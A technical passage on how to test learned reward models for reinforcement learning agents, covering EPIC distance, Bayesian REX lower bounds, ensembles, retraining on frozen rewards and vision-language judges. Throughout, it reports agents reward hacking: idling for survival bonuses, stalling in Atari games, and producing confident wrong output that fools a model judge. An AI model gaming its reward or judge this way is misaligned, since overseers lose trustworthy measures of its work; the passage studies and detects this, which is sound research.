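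For avoidance, EPIC has a more basic blind spot. Add a constant c to the reward at every step, and the standard form changes by

c + γc − c − γc = 0

The distance between the old and new rewards is therefore exactly zero. Gleave and colleagues assume that play never ends and that γ is below 1, so the constant can safely be ignored, but this isn't true in games that end at different times. In the earlier example of the shooter and the hider, a bonus of 0.05 per step is enough to reverse the ranking, yet the EPIC distance between the rewards with and without it is zero. The later distances have the same problem because they also ignore shaping, and a constant is a form of shaping under the same assumptions.

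A tester can reveal the difference by adding an "after the game" state that lasts forever and earns zero under both rewards. The bonus then applies only while the agent is alive, so it no longer cancels, provided the coverage distribution includes enough endings. Ranking whole episodes is usually easier.

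## Using uncertainty to flag a behaviour the reward may overrate

Counting ranking errors requires a true score or a person's ranking for comparison. Without either, a tester can still check how well the data support a high rating. Many reward functions fit the same dozen ranked demonstrations. If a behaviour has a high average return across these functions but a very low return under some of them, the demonstrations don't establish that it deserves a high rating. Bayesian REX, the 2020 method of Brown and colleagues, samples many such reward functions and scores a behaviour under each one.

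### Sampling rewards that fit the rankings

The method starts with a network that turns four successive screen images into 64 numbers, called features. Brown and colleagues trained it on five tasks at once, using 12 demonstrations. The tasks were to identify the action taken between two moments, predict the features that follow an action, estimate how many steps separate two moments, reconstruct the images, and tell better demonstrations from worse ones. Trained on the rankings alone, the network might have fitted accidental details of the 12 demonstrations. But estimating the number of steps also encourages features that track elapsed time, which makes survival bias easier to learn.

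The researchers then froze the network and made the reward a weighted sum of its features. If φ(s) stands for the features of situation s and w for the 64 weights, the reward is

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₆₄φ₆₄(s)

Let Φ be the sum of φ(s) over all the steps of a trajectory. Its return is then w · Φ, so each demonstration reduces to 64 totals that never need recalculating. The probability of the known rankings under the weights w is the product, over all 66 pairs of demonstrations, of the Bradley-Terry probability

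exp(w · Φ_better) / (exp(w · Φ_better) + exp(w · Φ_worse))

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) uses this probability to sample weights. It starts from random weights and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the change makes the rankings more probable, the sampler accepts it. If the change makes them half as probable, the sampler accepts it half the time and otherwise keeps the current weights. After many steps, the visited weights approximate the posterior, in which reward functions that fit the rankings better appear more often. The sampler rescales the weights each time so that their squares add up to 1, which puts all the returns on a common scale.

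Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of weights in about five minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian methods had to train an agent for every candidate reward, which would have taken more than ten hours per reward in Atari.

To score a policy, the researchers recorded 100 episodes and averaged their feature totals into a vector Φ. They stacked the sampled reward weights as the rows of a matrix W, so the product WΦ gives the policy's return under every sampled reward. The mean of these returns is the policy's predicted performance. The lower bound, or 0.05-VaR, is the return that the policy exceeds under 95% of the posterior. Because the episodes are averaged first, the bound reflects uncertainty about the reward rather than luck in individual games.

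### Why length can expose an idle agent

Suppose there are only two features, aliens destroyed and steps survived, and four sampled sets of weights. One agent does nothing for 10,000 steps, and another shoots 20 aliens in 600 steps.

| Weight per alien, per step | Does nothing | Shooter |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.03 | 300 | 38 |
| 1, 0.02 | 200 | 32 |
| 1, 0.02 | 200 | 32 |
| 1, −0.01 | −100 | 14 |
| Mean | 150 | 29 |
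| Worst case | −100 | 14 |

Doing nothing scores higher on the mean, while the shooter scores higher on the worst case, which stands in for the lower bound here. The sampled values of a step differ by up to 0.04, which adds up to a difference of 400 in the return over 10,000 steps but only 24 over 600. A long episode therefore magnifies both a step's value and the uncertainty about it.

The check works only if enough of the sampled rewards penalize idle steps. If the last weight per step were 0.01 instead of −0.01, the worst cases would be 100 for doing nothing and 26 for the shooter, so the bound would also rank doing nothing higher. The rule that the worst demonstration can't have a negative return makes this failure more likely, because it keeps strongly negative weights per step out of the sample.

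### Doing nothing in five games

Brown and colleagues compared a no-op policy with agents saved at four points while training on the game's score. The table shows the last of these checkpoints, which scored highest in all five games. The no-op policy scored zero in each game.

| Game | No-op, mean | Best checkpoint, mean | No-op, lower bound | Best checkpoint, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | 57.6 | −1,557.1 | 31.5 |
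| Breakout | 41.2 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | 526.2 | −31.7 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 55.8 | 842.5 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 150.5 | 3.8 | 63.8 |

In Enduro and Space Invaders, the no-op policy ranked below all four checkpoints on both measures. Doing nothing doesn't prolong those games, so there was little for the bound to correct. (The captions of the original tables credit the policy with a high mean in both games, which the numbers contradict.)

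Beam Rider is the method's clearest success. The no-op policy ranked first on the mean and last, by a wide margin, on the lower bound. Even here, its high mean came mostly from long episodes. The policy averaged only about 0.001 per step, against 0.019 for the best checkpoint. At that rate it would have earned about 3 over the checkpoint's 2,965 steps, so comparing the two at equal length would have caught the error without a posterior.

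In Seaquest, both measures ranked the no-op policy far above every checkpoint. Under the learned reward, the no-op policy earned about 0.025 per step, the same as the best checkpoint, so the reward seems to have measured little besides elapsed time. More than 95% of the posterior assigned idling a positive value, so there was no disagreement for the bound to reveal. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding a ranked no-op recording to the demonstrations.

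The Breakout result depends on when the recording stopped. The no-op policy ran for 7,000 steps in Breakout, but in Beam Rider and Seaquest it ran until the emulator's limit of 99,994. Breakout's screen stays frozen until the player releases the ball, so every step should earn the same reward. At the full length, the lower bound would be about 14, above those of all four checkpoints. A tester should check the sign of an idle policy's bound as well as its rank, because waiting longer will raise a positive bound.

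The bound also missed errors that had nothing to do with idling. In the equal-length Beam Rider test, the agent trained on the learned reward had a lower bound of 38.1, against 19.5 for the agent with over three times its score. For the hand-played Space Invaders recordings, sorting by the bound gives the same order as sorting by the mean, with hiding still in second place. In all four cases (the two agents, hiding, and the player who shot every other column), the bound was roughly half the mean, so using it did not change the ranking.

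### The false alarm in Breakout

Brown and colleagues also tested a Breakout agent trained on the most probable reward in the sample. It averaged 401 points, nearly ten times the best checkpoint's score. Its mean return of 98.2 was the highest in the test, but its lower bound was −370.2, far below the 1.0 for doing nothing. Rejecting policies with low bounds would therefore have discarded the best player and kept the idle one.

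The researchers explain that the best demonstration scored only 32 points. The agent broke bricks in the upper layers, which the demonstrations never reached, so the rankings couldn't rule out a reward for hitting only the lower ones.

Suppose one feature counts bricks broken in the upper layers. Its total is 0 in all 12 demonstrations, so its weight doesn't affect the probability of the rankings, and weights of +1 and −1 fit equally well. An agent that breaks 50 of these bricks gains 50 units of reward under one weight and loses 50 under the other. The lower bound reflects the loss, although the demonstrations contain no evidence that breaking those bricks is bad.

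More generally, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights, the variance of a policy's return is

Φᵀ Σ Φ

This can be large because a long episode makes the totals in Φ large, or because the policy does something whose value the demonstrations don't establish. Length can't be the main reason in Breakout, since the good agent's episodes averaged 8,780 steps, not much longer than the 7,000-step no-op recording. The no-op policy probably had the better bound because it never left the opening screen, which also appears in the demonstrations.

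The false alarm also depends on the features. Brown and Niekum's 2019 version of the method used 65 features learned from the rankings alone. In Breakout, the no-op policy had a mean of 6,256.2 and a lower bound of −134.9, while an agent averaging 419.7 points had a lower bound of 75.7, so the bound correctly flagged only the no-op policy. In Enduro, however, the best agent averaged 569.7 points but had the lowest bound of the six policies tested, −176.5. A checkpoint that averaged 7.7 points had a bound of −163.0. In Beam Rider, the two overrated agents had bounds of 61.2 and 46.5, higher than the best checkpoint's 9.6, so the bound failed to flag them.

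A high mean with a low bound is therefore a reason to watch the recording. The tester can't tell from these two numbers whether the agent is exploiting the reward or playing better than anyone in the data. Requiring a high bound before accepting an agent would also work against methods like T-REX, which are designed to learn to play better than the demonstrators.

### Ensembles and dropout

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with two ways to estimate uncertainty that take less computation. The first was an ensemble of five T-REX networks, each trained with a different random starting point and different snippets of the same demonstrations. The second was dropout, which randomly switches off half the inputs to a network's last layer. Brown and colleagues used 50 random dropout patterns, each of which gives a slightly different reward.

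The table counts how many of the four checkpoints ranked below the no-op policy. A perfect result is 0.

| Game | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, bound | Ensemble, mean | Ensemble, bound | Dropout, mean | Dropout, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Breakout | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Seaquest | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
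| Space Invaders | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ensemble did worse than the other two methods with agents that actually played, although it otherwise looks like the clear winner. Its mean misordered 8 of the 30 pairs of checkpoints, compared with 1 for Bayesian REX and none for dropout. In both Seaquest and Breakout, it ranked the worst of the four checkpoints above the other three. In Breakout, it also ranked two agents, with average scores of about 390 and 400 points, below all four checkpoints.

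In both games, the policies that the learned reward underrated mostly had longer episodes. This suggests that the networks had learned a negative reward per step, which training on equal-length snippets can't rule out. Such a reward ranks an idle agent last because it stays in the game longest. A tester who tried only the no-op policy would have taken its low rating as evidence that the reward model was accurate.

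The ensemble's lower bound raised false alarms too. In Space Invaders, agents averaging 1,143.7 and 928.0 points had bounds of −392.4 and −387.2, below the no-op policy's −311.9. With only five networks, the bottom 5% of returns may come from a single network. The bound also reflects luck, because the researchers pooled the returns of individual episodes instead of averaging them first. They shifted each network's returns so that the weakest checkpoint averaged zero, yet in Beam Rider that checkpoint still had a bound of −119.5, which can only come from differences between its episodes.

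Dropout ranked all the ordinary checkpoints correctly but badly overrated the no-op policy in three games. Episode length can't explain the error in Enduro, where the no-op policy lasted no longer than the weakest checkpoint but had a lower bound of 849.8, against 422.3 for the best checkpoint. Brown and colleagues cite the theoretical objection that dropout's spread doesn't shrink towards zero as data accumulate. The spread therefore doesn't necessarily measure uncertainty from having too few demonstrations.

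### Errors that all the sampled rewards share

Disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose network i overrates an idle step by b + eᵢ, where b is the same for every network and eᵢ varies. The ensemble's average error includes b, but its disagreement depends only on the eᵢ. If all five networks overrate idling by 0.02 per step, they give a no-op policy about 2,000 points of undeserved return over 99,994 steps, with no disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) formalizes this argument for groups of automated judges.

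Models that share training are especially likely to share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found this in reward models for language, where ensembles with shared pretraining reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. In Bayesian REX, all the samples use the same 64 features. If those features are the same for a hit and a near miss, no choice of weights can give the two different rewards. Brown and colleagues say that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the sampler has explored the posterior well and the rankings are accurate. They leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

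Some newer methods still treat disagreement as a sign of error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight where an agent's value estimates or simulated annotators disagree. The method assumes an upper limit on the reward's error that rises with this disagreement. The Seaquest result is a reason to be wary of that assumption for a learned posterior, which can be both confident and wrong.

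*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this kind of false confidence in a robot arm. Someone teaching the arm to carry a cup may guide it carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. The posterior can then be misleading about distance from the person. The method keeps what the demonstrations showed about the laptop, discards what they seemed to show about the person, and fills the gap by having the teacher compare options. In simulation, it outperformed the standard approach by 13.0% on average after five answers, and a study with 12 participants also found an improvement.

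In Seaquest, the same idea would replace the confident bonus for survival with a wide range of possible values, some negative. The no-op policy's lower bound would then drop sharply. But the 64 Atari features have no predefined meanings, unlike the robot's features, such as the distance to a person. The method also discards good information if it wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected.

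*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a faster sampling method. It varies 200 combinations of parameters from the whole network, whereas Bayesian REX varies only the last layer. It updates the posterior after each new answer without reprocessing earlier ones. In 12 simulated control tasks with 60 answers each, it ran over 40 times faster than MCMC on the last layer and about 5 times faster than a five-member ensemble.

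Zhou and Biyik also measured calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. Their method had the lowest calibration error, although they tested this on only one task with three runs. The test comparisons came from the same kind of recordings as the training data, so they don't show whether the posterior would become uncertain about an agent that hides or stalls. Agents trained on the different methods' rewards performed about equally well. Zhou and Biyik leave the use of the posterior against reward hacking to future work.

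### How cautious to be

A tester doesn't have to choose between the mean and the worst case. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several rules for combining reward models are limits or approximations of one formula:

cautious reward = −β log(average of exp(−r / β))

Here r is the reward under each model. A large β gives nearly the mean, and a β close to zero gives the worst case. Hahami and colleagues developed the formula for language models, but it also works on the returns in the two-feature example. At β = 1,000, doing nothing gets about 138 and the shooter 29. At β = 100, they are almost level, at 27 and 29. At β = 50, doing nothing falls to −31, while the shooter stays at 28. The ranking of an uncertain behaviour can therefore depend on the tester's choice of β, so it makes sense to report the ranking for several values.

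Caution also requires a reward that can go below zero. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) treats both the features and their weights as uncertain but never negative. This is reasonable for a language model that gets one score per answer. If someone summed such a reward over the steps of a game, idling could not score below zero under any sampled reward, and the no-op policy's lower bound couldn't become negative.

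*OPRIDE* (2026) adds caution during training by lowering the discount factor where value estimates vary most. This could directly limit survival bias, because a bonus of c per step, received forever, is worth 100c at a discount factor of 0.99 but only 10c at 0.9.

Other recent methods for control tasks do the opposite and steer the agent towards uncertain behaviour. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) gives a drone extra reward where the members of its ensemble disagree, and *UBP2* (2026) plans optimistically over uncertainty in the reward. This makes sense while people are still comparing clips, because the agent visits situations that they can then judge. Once the reward model is frozen, no new comparisons can correct it, and the same bonus would keep drawing the agent towards the behaviour that the model is most likely to score wrongly.

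## Training a new agent on the learned reward

A tester can rank only recorded behaviours, but an agent in training can find others. Suppose the learned reward badly overrates one behaviour in 100,000. If the tester picks 20 behaviours at random, the chance of including an overrated one is about 0.02%. An agent makes small changes to its play and keeps those that raise the learned return, so it can move gradually towards an overrated behaviour even if it starts out playing very differently. The dodging agent in Beam Rider arose this way. A tester should therefore also train new agents on the finished reward and check whether their true scores rise.

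### Running the test

1. Freeze the reward model, including any constants that shift or scale its output, so that the same screen always earns the same reward.
2. Start several agents from new random networks and train them on the frozen reward alone.
3. Save each agent at regular intervals, play test episodes with every saved version, and add up both rewards.
4. Plot the learned and true returns against training time, with a separate pair of curves for each agent.
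5. Train at least one agent on the true reward with the same settings, for comparison.

The agents have to be new because an agent that trained while people were still comparing clips also learned from earlier reward models, and it may play well because of those rather than the final one.

If the learned and true returns both rise, the reward is working for that agent. If the learned return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is reward hacking, and the versions saved around the point where the two diverge show how it began. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of environments, training on an imperfect reward past a critical point often lowers the true return. Measuring the true return only at the end of training can therefore miss an earlier peak.

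One agent isn't enough, because an agent trained from a different seed may behave differently. If 30% of training runs find a particular loophole, three runs have a 34% chance (0.7³) of all missing it, and ten runs have a 3% chance.

### Frozen rewards in Atari

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on learned rewards in nine Atari games. For each game, they froze the reward model from their best run with the full 6,800 comparisons and used it to train an agent from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside the reward, even though a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing.

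In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Its return under the learned reward rose during training while its game score collapsed. This experiment produced the agents that stalled on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge and below the window in Private Eye. Agents trained alongside the reward, with the help of demonstrations, had averaged about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, 52,000 in Private Eye and 35,000 in Hero, so the loopholes could not be detected from those scores.

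The published curves cover only one training run for each of these three games, so they show that the loopholes exist but not how often a new agent would find them. While people (or a program standing in for them) were still comparing clips, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in score, mainly when many of the labels were wrong.

### Retraining in simpler tasks

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied what makes retraining fail. Their first task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot earns reward for running forward and loses reward for effort. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward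 models and then five new agents on each model, for a total of 50 retraining runs.

The longer the original agent trained, the better it ran, but the worse the new agents did. In an example with eight million training steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while in one with a million they covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the first reward model learned to tell good running from slightly better running but little about how to get there from random movement, where a new agent starts. They report true returns but no test accuracy, so their results don't show whether a held-out set of comparisons would have revealed the problem.

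Their second task was a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The researchers used 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips and repeated the experiment with 20 seeds. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents did about equally well with one network or five, so the difference appeared only when new agents were trained.

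The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons gave little information about it, and some networks gave cells there very high rewards by accident. Averaging the networks' rewards reduces such errors, except those the networks share. Suppose the inner room is worth 10 per step, and a network's rewards for 200 outer cells scatter randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the 200 will typically be about 11, enough to draw an agent outside. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 4 / √5, or 1.8, and the typical highest value to about 5.

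In a smaller grid, training the original agent for longer didn't harm the new agents, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward eventually increased. A growing distance is therefore a reason to retrain an agent, but it doesn't prove the new agent will fail.

### High test accuracy and poor behaviour

A reward model can predict unseen comparisons almost perfectly, and an agent trained on it can still perform badly. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

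The researchers recorded a skilled agent while replacing between 0 and 100% of its actions with random ones. They compared every pair of recordings by true return, which gave 780 comparisons from 40 recordings, 7,140 from 120 and 52,326 from 324. The test set had 1,770 comparisons from 60 other recordings. They then trained agents for a million steps on either the learned or the true reward, with three seeds each.

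These are the results with 52,326 comparisons. Each pair of numbers gives the result for agents trained on the learned reward first, then for agents trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

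In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse agents a higher return. More data helped in Feeding, where the success rate rose from 6% with the smallest dataset to 60% with the largest. It didn't help in Reacher, where the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 even though test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%.

Tien and colleagues attribute these failures to causal confusion, meaning that the learned reward depends on something that accompanies success in the data but doesn't cause it. In Feeding, every successful recording approached the mouth from the front. The reward model gave higher reward to a smaller signed distance from the mouth, although only the size of the distance mattered. For example, if the reward is minus the signed distance, a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth (+10) earns −10, a spoon at the mouth earns 0, and a spoon behind the head (−10) earns +10. The robot therefore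 tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. No recording showed a spoon there, so the test comparisons couldn't reveal the error.

In Reacher, the model learned a slight preference for fast-moving joints. This hardly mattered in the recordings, but the new agent spun its arm so fast that the small preference outweighed everything else. Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs greatly improved the results. Someone testing on Atari can similarly blank out a counter on the screen, but can't remove every misleading pattern.

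Training also failed when the Feeding reward model couldn't observe what happened to the food. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward with the same limited view still learned to feed the person.

Tien and colleagues also compared two rewards for the Feeding task, one learned from noisy labels and one from error-free labels. On the recordings used for learning, the noisy-label reward was closer to the true reward by EPIC distance (0.136 against 0.165). On the situations that agents visited during training, the error-free-label reward was closer (0.130 against 0.164). A tester should therefore recalculate any error measure on the new agents' own play.

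Both studies used tasks much simpler than Atari. The robots' reward models received at most a few dozen numbers at each step rather than screen images. The 2018 frozen-reward experiment remains the more direct evidence about games.

### Why a small average error allows a large loss

A learned reward can score almost perfectly on a test and still produce a useless agent. Suppose good play in Space Invaders earns 0.4 points per step, and the learned reward is correct except in one safe corner, where it gives 1 instead of 0. Only 5 of every 10,000 labelled clips show a player waiting there.

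The average error over the labelled data is 0.0005 × 1 = 0.0005 per step. About 0.1% of randomly chosen pairs of clips include the corner, so test accuracy is at least 99.9%. But an agent that stays in the corner earns 1 per step under the learned reward, compared with 0.4 for good play, so training favours the corner and the regret is the full 0.4 points per step. If the corner were ten times rarer in the data, the average error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be the same. However small the limit on the average error, some dataset could meet it and still allow a large regret.

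The example depends on the overrated situation being rare in the data, the agent being able to reach it and stay there, and the reward there exceeding what good play earns. If the agent could spend only one step in ten in the corner and played well otherwise, it would lose just 0.04 points per step.

With enough coverage, a low error does give a guarantee. Let ε be the average error and p the share of the data that shows the rarest situation. The errors in all the situations then add up to at most ε / p. If an agent is optimal under the learned reward and play continues indefinitely,

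regret per step ≤ ε / p

In the example, ε / p is 0.0005 / 0.0005 = 1, which guarantees nothing because the regret can't exceed 0.4 anyway. To guarantee a regret below 0.04, the average error would have to be below 0.00002. In Atari, most possible screens never appear in the data, so p is zero and there is no guarantee.

Comparing the trained agent's own play can provide a different guarantee. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) considers a method that repeatedly trains an agent, has people compare its play with that of a reference policy, and updates the reward. If an update leaves the agent's policy unchanged, the comparisons already cover its current behaviour. The agent is optimal under the learned reward, so it scores at least as high as the reference policy under that reward. If the learned reward also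 matches every comparison, people must have ranked the agent at least as high as the reference policy too.

The proof assumes perfect training, error-free answers based on the quality of the agent's decisions, and a comparison of every possible agent trajectory with every possible reference-policy trajectory. It guarantees only that the agent is no worse than the reference policy, which may be poor. It does not cover a new agent that behaves differently.

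### How long to train

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new agents on rewards that combine a hand-written formula with a learned correction, using three seeds each in simulations of traffic control, pandemic restrictions and insulin dosing. The agents achieved nearly optimal results in all three tasks. Further training maintained or improved the results in traffic control and pandemic restrictions, but much longer training eventually made them worse in insulin dosing.

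One recommendation is to train new agents for the same number of steps as during reward learning. This may keep an agent from exploiting a fault in the learned reward, but the fault remains, and an algorithm that learns faster might find it sooner. A retraining test should therefore run well past the planned training length. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a stopping rule that provably avoids a fall in true return, but stopping early also doesn't repair the reward.

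### Errors that training misses

An agent can train successfully on a flawed reward. In their 2020 study, Brown and colleagues trained agents for 50 million frames on two rewards from Bayesian REX, the average of the sampled rewards and the most probable one. They also trained agents on the ensemble and dropout rewards. All scores for trained agents are averages over 30 episodes.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | Most probable reward | Ensemble | Dropout |
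|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 5,925.0 | 7,243.1 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 253.7 | 52.6 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 281.5 | 111.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,164.8 | 387.5 |

Both Bayesian REX agents beat the best demonstration in all five games, although in Seaquest the agent trained on the most probable reward did so by only six points, which could be chance. Yet Bayesian REX rated doing nothing in Seaquest far above playing. A tester who looked only at the agents' scores would have missed this error.

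Discounting may explain why training didn't find the strategy of doing nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward of about 0.025 per step for idling or playing adds up to at most 2.5, and an agent gets almost all of this within 500 steps. Until death is close, the agent therefore has little reason to prefer an episode of 100,000 steps to one of 2,000. Early in training, an agent also acts almost at random, so it rarely does nothing for long enough to discover the benefit.

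Training with a higher discount factor or from a different starting point could expose an error in the learned reward. A tester can train an agent to imitate the suspect behaviour, such as idling, and then continue training it on the learned reward. If the agent keeps idling while its learned return stays high, the error could also keep other agents idling once they start.

The Seaquest results also show that one ranking test predicts little about how well the trained agent will score. The ensemble correctly ranked the no-op policy last, but the agent trained on it scored zero. The ensemble appeared to give a negative reward at each step, which may have encouraged the agent to end the game quickly, though Brown and colleagues don't report how long the episodes lasted. Dropout ranked the no-op policy first in both Seaquest and Beam Rider. The agent trained on it scored zero in Seaquest but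 had the highest score of all in Beam Rider.

### A bad reward or an agent that failed to learn

A low score can also mean that the agent never got good at earning the learned reward. A tester can check this by comparing the agent's learned reward with that of a good reference player, such as an agent trained on the true reward or a skilled person.

| New agent's learned return | New agent's true return | Likely explanation |
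|---|---|---|
| Higher than the reference | Lower | The reward overrates the new agent's behaviour |
| Lower | Lower | The agent failed to learn, and the reward may still be good |
| Higher | Higher | The reward worked in this run |
| Lower | Higher | The reward underrates the new agent's behaviour |

Tien and colleagues used this comparison to rule out a training failure. In all three tasks and with every amount of data, the agents trained on the learned reward scored higher on the learned reward and lower on the true reward than those trained on the true reward. The Beam Rider agent that Brown and colleagues trained on Bayesian REX showed the same pattern over its first 2,000 steps.

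If both returns are low, the tester should try longer training or another algorithm before blaming the reward. Ibarz and colleagues list scores for two algorithms that learned from comparisons without demonstrations. In Enduro, their algorithm scored 1,600 and the one Christiano and colleagues had used scored 0. In Beam Rider, theirs scored 3,000 and the other scored 10,000. Each algorithm trained alongside its own reward model, so the rewards differed too, but gaps this large suggest that a reward shouldn't be judged by one algorithm.

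An agent trained on the true reward is a useful control, but its score is not an upper limit. In Private Eye, the control averaged 42,500 points, while the agent trained alongside a learned reward averaged 52,000. In Pong, the control scored 11 and the other agent scored 19. If the new agent and the control both fail, the task may be too hard for the algorithm, and the result is weak evidence about the learned reward.

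A tester can also take an agent that already plays well and continue training it on the frozen reward. If its learned return rises while its score falls, lack of skill can't explain the drop, because the agent has switched from good play to behavior that the reward rates higher.

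## Testing a vision-language model used as the judge

A vision-language model takes images or video and text, and answers questions about them. A researcher can use it as a reward without first collecting thousands of comparisons for one game, because it has learned from a wide range of pictures and text. But it can also reward an agent that only looks busy. Most of the evidence on this comes from robots and generated video, and very little comes from games.

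### What the model is asked

The simplest question to ask a vision-language judge is whether the task is done. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-VL five frames from a recording and a task instruction. The model output 1 or 0, which was the reward for the whole episode.

A second approach scores how far the agent got. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement of the task. In three simulated robot tasks, agents learned faster from progress scores predicted by a model than from success labels predicted by a model.

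The vision-language model can also replace human labellers by choosing the better of two recordings. A researcher then fits a reward network to the model's choices, as Christiano and colleagues did with human choices.

Asking the vision-language model whether the task is done suits Space Invaders poorly, because no single moment completes the game. Asking it to rate progress fits better, but if the scale starts at 1, adding up the ratings brings back survival bias, since even an agent that hides gets a point for every stretch of play. Subtracting 1 from every rating removes that bonus.

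### Approval for looking busy

Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg, using the judge's answer at every step as the only reward. Over five training runs, success as scored by the judge rose, but the arm never completed the task. On clips cut from demonstrations, the judge approved 5.3% of those in which the nut was not yet on the peg and only 0.6% of those in which it was. This may be why the arm failed, since it could get more reward by not finishing.

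*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in generated video, where no agent plays a game. A video generator receives a picture of a maze and produces a video of an object moving to the goal. The researchers trained it further using as the reward either the verdict of a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, or a score from a program that tracked the object and compared its route with the best one.

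| Training | Followed the best route exactly | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| Further training on the model's verdict | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| Further training on the route check | 61.1% | 75.0% |

Training on the judge's verdict made the generator worse than before. Liu and colleagues report that it learned to show confident, smooth movement along plausible but wrong paths, which the judge scored highly. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the drop in performance, because they don't count these cases and the example they print shows a different mistake. In that example, the judge gave a perfect score to a video with visible glitches and described it as free of them.

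Lee and colleagues examined individual mistakes a judge made when rating videos of a real robot. The judge was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained partly on robot data. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed, but only 2 to one that opened it. It also gave 5 to an attempt in which the robot was still holding a toy above the towel it should have put it on. The researchers then asked the model to describe each video. It identified the objects correctly, but it said that the robot pulled the handle in one failed attempt and placed the toy on the towel in the other, which the videos didn't clearly show. The model seems to have filled in how such a scene usually ends, and pretended play in a game could lead a judge to make the same error.

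These three examples don't show how common the errors are, but their cost was visible in training. Each figure below comes from 20 trials.

| Reward used for training | Toy moved onto the towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B, trained to score robot videos | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

Lee and colleagues also compared 22 models on 2,831 recordings. RoboReward 8B had the lowest average error, 0.67 points on the five-point scale, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came eleventh with 0.91. A failure rated 5 and a success rated 1 count as equally large errors in this average, although they affect training differently.

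### Why approving a failure does more harm

Suppose an agent completes a task in 10% of its honest attempts. A judge approves every success and, on average, 5% of failures, so an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. But the judge mistakenly approves one particular pose 60% of the time. Holding that pose earns an average of 0.6, so training favours it.

Suppose another judge rejects every failure but also rejects half the successes. An honest attempt then earns only 0.05, and everything else earns nothing. The agent learns more slowly, but it is still rewarded only for success. Rejecting successes does serious harm if the judge approves almost nothing, or if it always rejects one good style of play, which the agent then learns to avoid.

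Two standard measures, precision and recall, separate these errors. Precision is the share of approved recordings that are real successes, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge approves. *FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards built on a video-language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent a video or a text, without asking the model any questions.

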